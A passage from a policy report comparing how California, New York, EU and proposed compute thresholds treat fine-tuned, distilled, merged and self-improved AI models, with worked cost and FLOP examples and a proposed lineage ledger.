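- a model fine-tuned on its own best answers, because the teacher is not larger than the student;
- a student that matches its teacher only at hacking or mathematics, unless "similar capabilities" can mean similar in one field;
- a student of a distilled model, because the teacher has to be a frontier model that qualified on its own training compute and cost.

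The self-training loops described earlier would therefore not have been covered, although some of the data in the Athanor campaign came from stronger models. That campaign cost about $12,000 including the agents' inference, a small fraction of the $5 million minimum. Even Model M's entire original training would have cost about $4.5 million at the optimistic chip price, so a company could have trained a model of that size from scratch on a frontier model's outputs and stayed just under the minimum. At higher cloud prices, the training would have cost more than $5 million.

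The duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A start-up that distilled a model for $6 million would therefore have had no duties, even though its model counted as a frontier model. Cooley also reports that a large developer had to spend more than $5 million on a single frontier model. That condition appears in an earlier New York State Senate print of the bill, but the December text uses the $5 million figure only in the distillation clause. Both versions include the $100 million minimum, so the start-up would be exempt under either.

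The clause therefore applied mainly to companies that were already large developers. If one of them trained a big model and distilled a small, cheap version for mass use, it needed a safety protocol for both. That duty would have been useful because outsiders can run and modify a small model more easily, but it would not have applied to an independent group that had downloaded the weights.

### What the March amendment removed

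New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) repealed the December text and adopted California's definitions almost word for word. It removed the distillation clause and both compute-cost tests. Under the new definitions, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the 10^26 threshold, and a $500 million revenue test determines who is a large frontier developer. Hochul signed the bill on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

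When Hochul signed the first version, her memorandum criticised its "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and she had already agreed changes with the legislature. Her criticism concerned the act as a whole. New York seems to have dropped the distillation clause because it adopted California's definitions, which never had one. Companies benefit from having the same definitions in both states, but the dropped clause was the only provision in either state's law that traced a model's abilities back to another model's outputs.

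California's wording does not easily cover models trained on another model's answers. A developer that trains a student from scratch on a teacher's answers modifies no preceding model. If it instead fine-tunes Model M on those answers, the preceding model is Model M, and the count starts from 3.6 × 10^24 operations. The teacher's 10^26 operations do not count in either case, even if a court accepts that developers inherit the compute of models they modify.

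Another deletion drew less notice but may have mattered more. The December text required large developers to describe in detail how they tested whether a model could be modified, run "with increased computational resources", combined with other software or used to create another frontier model in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. That list covers fine-tuning, inference-time search, scaffolds and building successor models. The original developer had to consider these possibilities in advance, so the duty applied regardless of how much compute a later user would spend. The December text also prohibited deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act requires a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, but it lists none of these ways of improving a model and has no such prohibition.

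The amendment kept or added some powers that California lacks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the act and consider extra reporting requirements. The office might be able to clarify what computing power a person "has used". It probably could not restore the distillation clause by rule, because the statute now defines a frontier model by its own training compute alone. From 2028, the office can use its annual report to recommend changes.

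New York also defines a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, so companies that train a model together cannot avoid the threshold just by dividing the operations among themselves. Someone who downloads published weights and has no contact with their developer is not acting in concert with it, so the definition does not settle the inheritance question. Accredited New York universities are exempt for academic research on AI models, however much compute they use.

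### Three cases under each law

The table applies the four texts to Model M after 1,000 rounds of fine-tuning, to the open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations after a small group spends $1,000 fine-tuning it, and to a distilled model. The distilled example assumes that a start-up spends $6 million, enough for 5 to 9 × 10^24 operations, to train a small model from scratch on a frontier model's answers, and that the small model's capabilities are similar to the frontier model's.

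| Law | Model M, fine-tuned 1,000 times | 2 × 10^26 model, cheaply fine-tuned | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Outside: the original is not a covered model | No duties for the group; the original developer had to plan for such changes | Outside: below 10^26 and not a copy of a covered model |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Outside: 4–5% of the threshold | Probably no duties for the group; a short report and incident reporting if it inherits the compute | Outside: 5–9% of the threshold |
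| RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Outside: below 10^26 | No duties for the group; the original developer had to test for modification | A frontier model, but no duties for the start-up |
| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, if the model has a link to New York | Same as SB 53 |

None of the four texts would clearly have placed a duty on the person who improves the model in any of these cases. Model M falls outside all four because its own training is too small, and the distilled model falls outside three of them for the same reason. The December version of the RAISE Act treats the distilled model as a frontier model, but the start-up has not spent the $100 million on training frontier models that would make it a large developer. The laws attach duties to people who train at great expense, which the group improving the 2 × 10^26 model has not done. The two older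 texts would have partly made up for this by requiring the original developer to examine what others could do with its model, but not in the case of Model M, whose developer was below the threshold from the start.

### Pressure from Washington

Federal action may displace the state laws before anyone settles their meaning. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that an executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The firm considers the California and New York acts likely targets. The White House has also urged Congress to override state AI laws with federal law. In March 2026 Cooley advised companies that both acts would stand until Congress or the courts intervened.

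*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft of 2 June in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. Roll Call, a news outlet that covers Congress, reports that the draft uses the same $500 million revenue test as California, and quotes a critic who says it does too little to justify pre-empting state safeguards. Under that test, the framework requirement would again not apply to a small group with downloaded weights. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill text dated 22 July, would go beyond publication and require mitigation adequate to ensure that a frontier model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

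Other states have begun to borrow California's language. A Massachusetts bill repeats California's definitions of an AI model and of catastrophic risk. Shared definitions make compliance easier for companies that operate in several states, but if a state also adopts California's definition of a frontier developer, its law will have the same uncertainty about whose compute counts.

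## The European one-third rule and the choice between relative and absolute thresholds

California's statute leaves open whether someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model inherits the compute that trained it. In the European Commission's view, the original training does count towards the modified model's total, but the person who modifies the model normally has no duties until the modification alone has used more than a third as much compute as the original training. This threshold is relative because it scales with the compute used in the original run, whereas the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 are absolute.

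### One model, one running total

Article 51(2) of the AI Act bases its presumption of high-impact capabilities on the cumulative compute used in training. Under Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, this includes the compute for everything a developer does to make the model more capable before deploying it. The recital gives pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as examples.

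The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission applies these provisions. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

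Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run. Anything the provider later does to the model, or has someone else do on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, whether before or after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm's comparison of the final text with the consultation draft, notes that the compute test for creating a new model now applies only to downstream actors.

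If Model M's own developer ran the self-improvement loop, every round would therefore add to the original 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 6,200 rounds if the developer kept one generated token in ten. The developer must estimate the total before pre-training starts, track it throughout the model's life, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold. Counting compute over the model's whole life seems to go further than Recital 111, which mentions only compute used before deployment, although releasing a retrained version is arguably a new deployment.

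### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act recognises that people may turn an existing model into a new one, but it has no test for when this makes them providers. The Commission asks whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and uses the one-third figure as an indicator of such a change. A modification that uses less compute could still qualify. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) stresses that compute is not the only possible criterion, and tests of the modified model's behaviour could be another.

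The new provider's obligations depend on whether the original model poses systemic risk. If it does not, nobody has to test the modified model for dangerous abilities, but the new provider has to document the modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. Releasing the modified model and its weights under a free and open-source licence usually removes the documentation duty.

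If the original model poses systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to pose it too, and the modifier takes on all the resulting duties. The Commission's reason is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which was also the assumption behind SB 1047.

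These duties also depend on placing the model on the European market, which means supplying it there in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Internal use can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. A group that improves Model M privately, over any number of rounds, would generally not become a provider if it supplies the model to nobody and builds no service on it.

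### Model M and the one-third line

A third of Model M's training compute is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 5,000 rounds of fine-tuning on a billion tokens each. At $300 a round, this costs $1.5 million, and a machine with eight H100s would need almost twelve years. Because each token takes the same compute in fine-tuning as in pre-training, a quicker way to calculate the threshold is to take a third of the original tokens, here five trillion out of fifteen.

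Orrick notes that the guidelines contain no rule on whether successive changes by one modifier add up. If each round of a loop counted separately, no round would come near the threshold. The guidelines emphasise cumulative compute elsewhere, which favours adding the changes up, and the figures here assume that they are added.

If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate how much compute the original model took, a fallback threshold applies. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk. For any other general-purpose model it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, because the Commission generally regards a model that produces language as general-purpose above 10^23. Under this lower threshold, which is 36 times stricter than the ordinary rule, Model M's modifier would become a provider after 139 rounds, at a cost of $42,000.

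The table applies both versions to Model M, to Llama 3.1 405B and to the open-weight model with 2 × 10^26 operations from the California example. The costs use the same chip price and utilisation as before.

| Original model | Training compute, FLOP | Threshold if compute is known | Fallback threshold | Fallback is stricter by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 ($1.5 million) | 3.3 × 10^22 ($42,000) | 36 times |
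| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 ($16 million) | 3.3 × 10^24 ($4.2 million) | 4 times |
| Larger open-weight model | 2 × 10^26 | 6.7 × 10^25 ($83 million) | 3.3 × 10^24 ($4.2 million) | 20 times |

For Llama 3.1 405B, a billion-token round takes 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, so anyone modifying the model reaches the ordinary threshold after about 5,200 rounds and the fallback threshold after about 1,370.

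The fallback produces an odd jump at 10^25 FLOP. The threshold is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an undocumented original just below that level and a hundred times higher for one just above it. But the fallback should seldom apply to open-weight models. Anyone can work out the number of parameters from the published files, so only the number of training tokens may be missing, and a modifier who wants to avoid the stricter threshold has good reason to estimate it. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent. For Model M, that margin puts the ordinary threshold between 3,500 and 6,500 rounds.

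The Athanor campaign, scaled up to Model M, would take about 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP at realistic utilisation. It would need to be 27 times larger to reach the ordinary threshold. It would exceed the fallback threshold if all its jobs count, but fall below it if only the training jobs do.

### What counts as training compute

The guidelines define training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, or when a provider is checking whether a model belongs to that class, it is the cumulative amount, which in principle includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

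The difference is large for synthetic data. The cumulative amount includes the forward passes that generate non-public training data, even if the developer discards most of the output. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count all 100. A modifier of Model M who keeps one token in ten would reach the one-third threshold after about 1,150 rounds under the cumulative count, instead of 5,000. But Model M is below 10^25 FLOP, so the narrower definition applies.

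The guidelines do not mention rollouts, the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. Rollouts clearly belong in the cumulative amount, but it is less certain that they contribute "directly" to an update, because the model generates them before the update.

Erben and colleagues use almost the same phrase but do include the attempts, arguing that they depend on the model's current state and have little value for training a different model. In their example, AlphaGo Zero, searching for a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took 10^11, or 540 times less. A count that left out the search would miss nearly all the compute used to train that program. Including the attempts has a much smaller effect for GRPO on Model M, where it lowers the threshold from 5,000 rounds to 3,750. Their study does not represent the Commission's position.

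The Commission also lists compute that providers may leave out of the cumulative amount:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- training the teacher model used in distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models;
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming;
- research that improves the model only through "lessons learnt by humans".

The last two exclusions fit a human research team better than an automated loop. In Athanor, agents ran the experiments and decided what to try next, and test scores determined which versions were kept. Those evaluations were hardly "purely diagnostic", and the lessons from failed runs went mostly to the agents. A literal reading of the guidelines would count much of this work when an AI system does it but exclude it when people do. Nothing in the text suggests that the Commission considered this case.

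The exclusion for public data exists because nobody can reliably tell public synthetic data from other public data. But it also means a developer could cut the compute that counts by more than three quarters just by publishing the billion tokens it kept in a round and the nine billion it discarded.

The guidelines are clearer than California's statute about inherited compute. If a model starts from existing weights, its cumulative total includes the compute that trained those weights, and the same applies to merged models. Averaging the weights of three independently trained models of Model M's size gives a total of 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, although the averaging itself takes almost no compute. Erben and colleagues point out that merging adds up the models' compute without a proportional increase in capabilities.

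A modified model that inherits the original's training compute can cross the threshold for systemic risk without its modifier becoming a provider under the one-third rule. Suppose someone downloads a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold, but the modifier has added only 22 per cent of the original compute and so is not a provider on the compute criterion. The original provider did not carry out the modification. This gap exists for originals between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could close it by treating the crossing itself as a significant change in systemic risk. Model M is too small to fall into the gap, because its modifier becomes a provider at a total of 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below 10^25.

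### The reason for a fraction

The Commission chose a relative threshold because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute on a larger model, ten times as much if the model has ten times as many parameters. If the threshold were a fixed number of operations, people could change small models much more than large ones before any duty applied, and the Commission wants to treat models equally regardless of size.

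This justifies a threshold that grows with the number of parameters, but the one-third rule also grows with the number of tokens in the original training. Another model of 40 billion parameters might be trained on 800 billion tokens, following the rule of thumb of 20 per parameter. A billion-token round takes the same compute on this model as on Model M, but its modifier becomes a provider after 267 rounds, compared with 5,000 for Model M. A heavily trained model may plausibly need more new data before its general abilities change, but the Commission does not make this argument, and it gives no calculation for choosing a third instead of, say, a tenth.

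The European Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the one-third criterion at present. It describes the rule as primarily forward-looking and expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute. The Commission can amend the guidelines when technology or the market changes, and it can adjust the 10^25 threshold under Article 51(3) through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. In May 2026, its official page for the guidelines still listed only the text of 18 July 2025.

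### The 15 per cent proposal

Pistillo and Villalobos do offer a calculation for their fraction. They wanted to separate ordinary fine-tuning from disguised retraining, so they looked for the smallest amount of extra training that brings a detectable improvement. They used data from the 2022 study behind Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, on how prediction error, or loss, falls as training compute grows. By their estimate, the loss has a standard deviation of about 1 per cent, so a fall of 2 per cent is enough to be 95 per cent sure of a real improvement. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is training compute, the compute has to grow by a factor of

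0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144.

That is an increase of 14.4 per cent, which they round up to 15. The arithmetic is correct. By the same formula, adding a third of the original training compute, the Commission's threshold, would lower the loss by 4.2 per cent, and one of Model M's billion-token rounds would lower it by 0.001 per cent.

The formula's assumptions are less secure. It lets the whole loss shrink towards zero, but text is partly unpredictable, and scaling laws often include a constant that no amount of training removes. Cutting the total loss by 2 per cent would take 31 per cent more compute if this constant made up half the loss, and twice the compute if it made up four fifths. The Chinchilla law also describes training runs in which model size and data grow together, while fine-tuning usually leaves the size unchanged.

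A bigger problem is that the 2 per cent is a calculated fall in pre-training loss, which is a poor guide to the effects of targeted fine-tuning. This loss is an average over many kinds of text, so a model can become much better at hacking or mathematics while its loss barely changes or even rises. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on particular tasks with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on school mathematics rose from 45 to 68 per cent after additional training that took about 2 per cent. For Model M, 2 per cent is 300 rounds, or $90,000. Pistillo and Villalobos could fairly answer that they were looking for new general capabilities, but a specific ability may make a model dangerous.

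Their worked example wrongly states that, with the 15 per cent rule, a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations would be covered by the US threshold of 10^26. Adding 15 per cent brings it only to 1.7 × 10^25. The original model would need 8.7 × 10^25 operations for a 15 per cent addition to reach the threshold. They may have taken 15 per cent of the threshold instead of 15 per cent of the model's compute. The mistake affects their argument that regulators could cope with the rule, because they base it on the number of developers with models above 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which was fewer than ten at the end of 2024.

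The proposal also differs from the European rule in that passing 15 per cent only adds the fine-tuning compute to the total, and the main duties still begin at 10^26 FLOP. Model M would pass 15 per cent after 2,250 rounds, with a total of 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about 4 per cent of the 10^26 threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest adding a duty to report at 15 per cent, which would be the only consequence for Model M.

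### Counting pre-training only

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, partly to avoid the burden of measuring every version again. They also argue that a cumulative total has no empirical basis, because existing scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute. This is a good objection to the 15 per cent proposal, which applies a law about pre-training to fine-tuning. But the lack of a scaling law for fine-tuning does not show that its effects are small, and Heim and Koessler accept that they can be large. To account for these effects, they would apply fine-tuning and other enhancements when testing the pre-trained model, then repeat the tests periodically and for each new model family.

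Their argument that fine-tuning adds little compute depends on developers' habits, and DeepSeek-R1's larger post-training share shows that those habits can change. Heim also co-wrote the study by Erben and colleagues, which proposes counting fine-tuning, although its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it. Under that proposal, developers could skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20 per cent of total compute. The 20 per cent figure is based on measurement error. Estimates based on hardware differ from those based on model size by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and taking the geometric mean of the two reduces the discrepancy to about 18 per cent.

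If only pre-training counted, Model M's total would stay at 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP however many rounds followed. This would matter little for someone who runs a few rounds on a downloaded copy, but a lot for the original developer, who could run tens of thousands. The European rule counts all of the developer's rounds.

### A fixed cap on post-training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose absolute limits instead. Their draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need advance approval from inspectors. This is the strictest of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, and the only one that bans post-training above a fixed amount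 of compute.

Any training of a model that existed before the agreement would count as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Governments cannot stop people from using models whose weights are already public, but Scher and colleagues think they can prevent large modifications. People could therefore keep running Model M, but fine-tuning it would require approval after 42 rounds and become illegal after 417, by which point the fine-tuning would have cost about $125,000. The cap is a twelfth of the European one-third threshold. Crossing it would violate the treaty, while crossing the European threshold leads mainly to paperwork.

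The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, by gradients or other methods of search and learning. This would include a model that edits its own weights directly, as well as iterative self-play. A continuous loop would therefore probably count as a single run, but the definitions contain no rule for adding up separate runs.

The draft's enforcement rules are weaker for the post-training cap than for the ban on large training runs. Only groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, which they consider somewhat impractical. At the same speed, 10^23 takes 73 days, so someone with 16 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, could exceed the post-training cap on Model M without using a monitored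 facility.

### Relative and absolute lines compared

The table shows how much a model can be modified before each rule has an effect. SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold applied only to models originally trained with more than 10^26 operations.

| Rule | Type | Model M | Model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Effect of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Absolute | 417 rounds | 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
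| Pistillo and Villalobos | Relative, 15% | 2,250 rounds | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Fine-tuning counts towards the total |
| EU, original's compute known | Relative, one third | 5,000 rounds | 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP | Modifier becomes a provider |
| SB 1047, vetoed | Absolute | Not covered | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Modifier becomes a developer |
| Heim and Koessler | Pre-training only | No limit | No limit | None |

The European threshold, a third of the original model's training compute, equals MIRI's cap when the original took 3 × 10^23 FLOP. It is lower than the cap for models trained with less compute and higher for models trained with more. The guidelines include an unnamed model with 1.7 billion parameters and 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP of training. MIRI's cap would allow 9.8 trillion tokens of further training on it but only 417 billion on Model M. The Commission wants to avoid this unequal treatment, but it may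 be an advantage for MIRI, since the larger model is probably more capable to begin with and needs less improvement to become dangerous.

Relative thresholds give strange results for very large models. Someone could use 6 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of about $75 million, to modify a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and still not become a provider under the compute criterion. A company that trained a new model with a sixth as much compute, 10^25 FLOP, would already be at the threshold for systemic risk. Lawmakers could avoid this by setting the threshold at a third of the original model's training compute or a fixed amount, whichever is lower. The European fallback already works like a fixed limit, but it applies only to modifiers who do not know the original's compute.

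An absolute threshold is easier to apply because modifiers only need to count their own operations, while a relative one also requires the original model's training compute, which its developer may not have published. But the European fraction is high enough to exempt nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at the 10^23 level where the Commission's rules for general-purpose models begin. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone on the model-sharing site Hugging Face at the end of 2024. Even if most of them never reach the European market commercially, a threshold low enough to cover ordinary fine-tuning would affect far more people than the rules for original models do.

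Both kinds of threshold give people a reason to choose carefully which model they modify. A model that its developer trained for a long time can be modified more before crossing a relative threshold, while a small model can be modified more before crossing an absolute one. The one-third rule doesn't apply to training a new model on another model's answers, because no existing model is modified, but the new model's own training compute still counts.

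Lowering the fraction would not solve the problem of targeted improvements that use little compute. Developers' ordinary fine-tuning usually takes around 1 per cent of pre-training compute, while the large gains on particular tasks cited by Pistillo and Villalobos, and by Erben and colleagues, took between 0.1 and 2 per cent. Any fraction low enough to cover those gains would also cover much ordinary fine-tuning. Even a threshold of 0.1 per cent would allow Model M's modifier 15 rounds, at a total cost of $4,500.

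## Adding up modification compute along a model's lineage

Suppose a group downloads Model M and fine-tunes it with 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of its original training compute. This takes 3,000 rounds of a billion tokens and costs $900,000 at the earlier price. A second group downloads the result and adds the same amount, then a third group does the same. No group crosses the European one-third threshold, but together they have added 60 per cent of Model M's original training compute.

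Chains like this already exist, though probably with much smaller additions of compute. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They counted 191,072 links between a model and a fine-tuned version of it, and 10,965 chains of four models, each fine-tuned from the one before.

### Choosing the base

The European Commission compares a modification's compute with that of "the original model", but does not specify in its section on modifiers which model that is when someone modifies an already modified model. The result of the comparison also depends on whether each group is responsible only for the compute it added.

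| What counts | Compared with | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | First to cross one third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own addition | Model M, the root | 20% | 20% | 20% | Nobody |
| Own addition | Parent's total, including inherited compute | 20% | 16.7% | 14.3% | Nobody |
| Own addition | Only what the parent's maker added | 20% | 100% | 100% | Group 2 |
| All additions so far | Model M, the root | 20% | 40% | 60% | Group 2 |
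| All additions so far | Running total, including the new addition | 16.7% | 28.6% | 37.5% | Group 3 |

Comparing each modification with the parent's total compute is the most lenient choice, because the base grows at every step. Four groups that each add just under a third of their parent's total could take Model M past 10^25 FLOP without any of them becoming a provider on the compute criterion. With the root model's compute as the base, it would take six groups. Counting only the compute that the parent's maker added gives absurd results, since anyone who downloads a model that its maker fine-tuned for $300 would become a provider by spending a little over $100 on modifying it.

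Counting all additions accounts for the whole chain of modifications but places the duties on later modifiers. Group 2 becomes a provider for the same amount of work that left Group 1 with no duties. Anyone who later spends $300 on Group 3's model also exceeds the threshold. The rule would therefore need a minimum contribution, and collaborators could split their work to stay below it unless the law treats them as one person, as New York's law does.

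Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning that exceeds 15 per cent "in one instance or in the aggregate". This covers a developer who fine-tunes a model in several stages, but they do not say whether to add together fine-tuning by different developers. Erben and colleagues are clearer about the absolute threshold. If one company does large-scale post-training on another's model, they would require notification once the combined compute of the original training and the post-training is reasonably certain to exceed that threshold.

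### What a ledger would hold

Adding up compute across groups requires a record that is passed along with the model. Each entry would give the parent, the method, the FLOP added, the maker and the date. It could also include a fingerprint of the weights (a short code calculated from the file) so that nobody could attach the entry to a different model. The table continues the example with a fourth group, which fine-tunes Model M separately, and a fifth, which averages two of the resulting models.

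| Model | Parent | Method | FLOP added | Maker | Date | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | None | Pre-training | 3.6 × 10^24 | Developer | January | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| A | M | Fine-tuning | 7.2 × 10^23 | Group 1 | March | 4.32 × 10^24 |
| B | A | Fine-tuning | 7.2 × 10^23 | Group 2 | May | 5.04 × 10^24 |
| C | B | Fine-tuning | 7.2 × 10^23 | Group 3 | July | 5.76 × 10^24 |
| D | M | Fine-tuning | 7.2 × 10^23 | Group 4 | July | 4.32 × 10^24 |
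| E | C and D | Weight averaging | Almost none | Group 5 | August | 6.48 × 10^24 |

A model's total is the FLOP added by the model and all its ancestors, with each ancestor counted once. Work on one branch does not count toward models on another, so Model C's total excludes Group 4's work. The branches merge in Model E. Adding the totals of C and D gives 1.008 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but counts Model M's pre-training twice. Erben and colleagues recommend counting a shared base model once and then adding the compute unique to each branch, which gives 6.48 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's rule on merged weights does not mention shared ancestors, but counting them once is the natural reading because Model M was trained only once.

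The fine-tuning method affects the FLOP figure. Many people fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. By Erben and colleagues' formula, each frozen weight takes four operations per token instead of six, so a billion-token round on Model M takes about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP instead of 2.4 × 10^20.

Their proposals would leave gaps in such a ledger. Their list of documents for regulators includes the cluster, its utilisation, the training time, the architecture and the method of estimation, but not the parent model. Their 20 per cent exemption from detailed tracking would cover Group 1's addition, which is only 16.7 per cent of Model A's total. If every group applied the exemption to its own step, the recorded total would stay at 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP down the whole chain. The exemption has to apply to the three additions combined, which make up 37.5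 per cent of Model C's total.

Erben and colleagues point out that the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their compute, training time and energy use. Groups 1 to 3 are not providers under the compute criterion, so Group 3 may have no way to get the figures it needs from Groups 1 and 2.

### What belongs in an entry

Erben and colleagues call their accounting rule "inclusionary by default", which means that a technique counts unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. A developer counts a computation if it directly updates the final model's weights or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

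They apply this to the preference tuning of Tülu 405B. Several models answered a set of prompts, and another model graded the answers. Other developers could reuse the graded answers, so this work does not count. A frozen copy of Tülu then calculated how likely it was to give each answer. Those numbers are useless for training any other model, so this step counts, and it adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six.

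Compute is harder to count when merged models have no common ancestor. If a developer averages the weights of three such models, each the size of Model M, Erben and colleagues would add up their training compute. But if the developer uses them to start a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parts for each token, they would count only the largest model's compute. The total before any further training would then be 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.08 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues argue that the mixture mostly draws on abilities its parts already have, but concede that developers could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The Commission counts the compute used to train inherited weights in both cases, so it avoids this discrepancy.

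Distillation raises the question of how to count the teacher's compute. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion active parameters, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, supplies probabilities for every next token in a billion-token training round for Model M. This takes 8 × 10^20 FLOP of inference, more than three times the compute of the training itself. Erben and colleagues would count the inference and the student's training, for a total of 1.04 × 10^21 FLOP, but not the teacher's training. Counting the teacher's training in full would put every student above 10^26 FLOP, even one that cost a few hundred dollars. Dividing it among the students would not work either, because each student's share would shrink whenever someone trained another. The ledger could instead name the teacher without adding its training compute.

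Many developers can also train on the same synthetic data. If a model of Model M's size generates ten billion tokens and a thousand developers train on them, their ledgers would record a total of 8 × 10^23 FLOP for data that took 8 × 10^20 FLOP to generate. This is double counting if the aim is to measure how much compute people have used, but if the aim is to estimate what each model can do, every entry should include the full amount, because every model had the full benefit of the data. Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommend leaving out the compute used to generate reusable data, because it is hard to tell which model wrote a dataset and because they want to treat companies that generate data in the same way as companies that buy it. They acknowledge that this fits poorly with Recital 111, which lists synthetic data generation.

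Whether to count discarded experiments matters most for self-improvement. Suppose a loop trains 24 variants of Model M on a billion tokens each, keeps the best one, and does this ten times. It uses 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP, but only ten of the 240 training runs are in the final model's ancestry. Erben and colleagues would exclude discarded branches, so they would count only 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 4 per cent of the total. They treat failed experiments as a contribution to general knowledge, but this loop improves the model by selection, and it can't select the best of 24 variants without training the other 23. The Commission accepts this argument for synthetic data and counts discarded samples too.

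### Lower thresholds for reused models

Adding up operations misses much of what a model gains from its predecessors, so Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two changes to the threshold. The first would cover a student model whenever its teacher is above the threshold, even if the developer never releases the teacher. New York's repealed distillation clause worked similarly but had a cost minimum. The second change would divide the threshold by about ten for reused models, lowering it to 10^24 FLOP in Europe and 10^25 FLOP in the United States.

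The factor of ten is at the high end of their evidence. They cite student models with about a tenth of their teachers' parameters, but these models are not necessarily as capable as their teachers. In reinforcement learning, they report that reusing earlier agents saved a factor of 10 to 15 when the goal was to match the old agent, but only 2 to 5 when the goal was to surpass it. Their chart of distilled language models shows a saving of up to 60 per cent, or a factor of 2.5. If someone fine-tunes Model M on a larger model's answers, the choice of factor determines whether it exceeds the European threshold. Model M is well above the threshold of 10^24 that a factor of ten gives, but just below the 4 × 10^24 that a factor of 2.5 gives.

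Pistillo and Villalobos make a similar proposal for model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and trains the larger one. They estimate that this saves 20 to 76 per cent of training compute, and suggest a European threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP for expanded models, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious. Suppose someone expands Model M to 80 billion active parameters and trains it on five trillion tokens. The new training takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to 6 × 10^24. That is above both suggested thresholds but below 10^25.

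If the total already includes inherited compute, a lower threshold partly double-counts the benefit of starting from an existing model. But inherited compute can be a poor measure of that benefit. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos present, starting from a small trained model halved the compute needed to train a large one, even though the small model took only 1 per cent of the total compute to train.

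### Finding the parent without the maker's help

Hugging Face lets people tag a model with its parent and label the model as a fine-tune, merge, adapter or compressed copy. These tags are the closest thing to a public lineage record, but many are missing. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found that more than 60 per cent of models on the site had no information about their origins.

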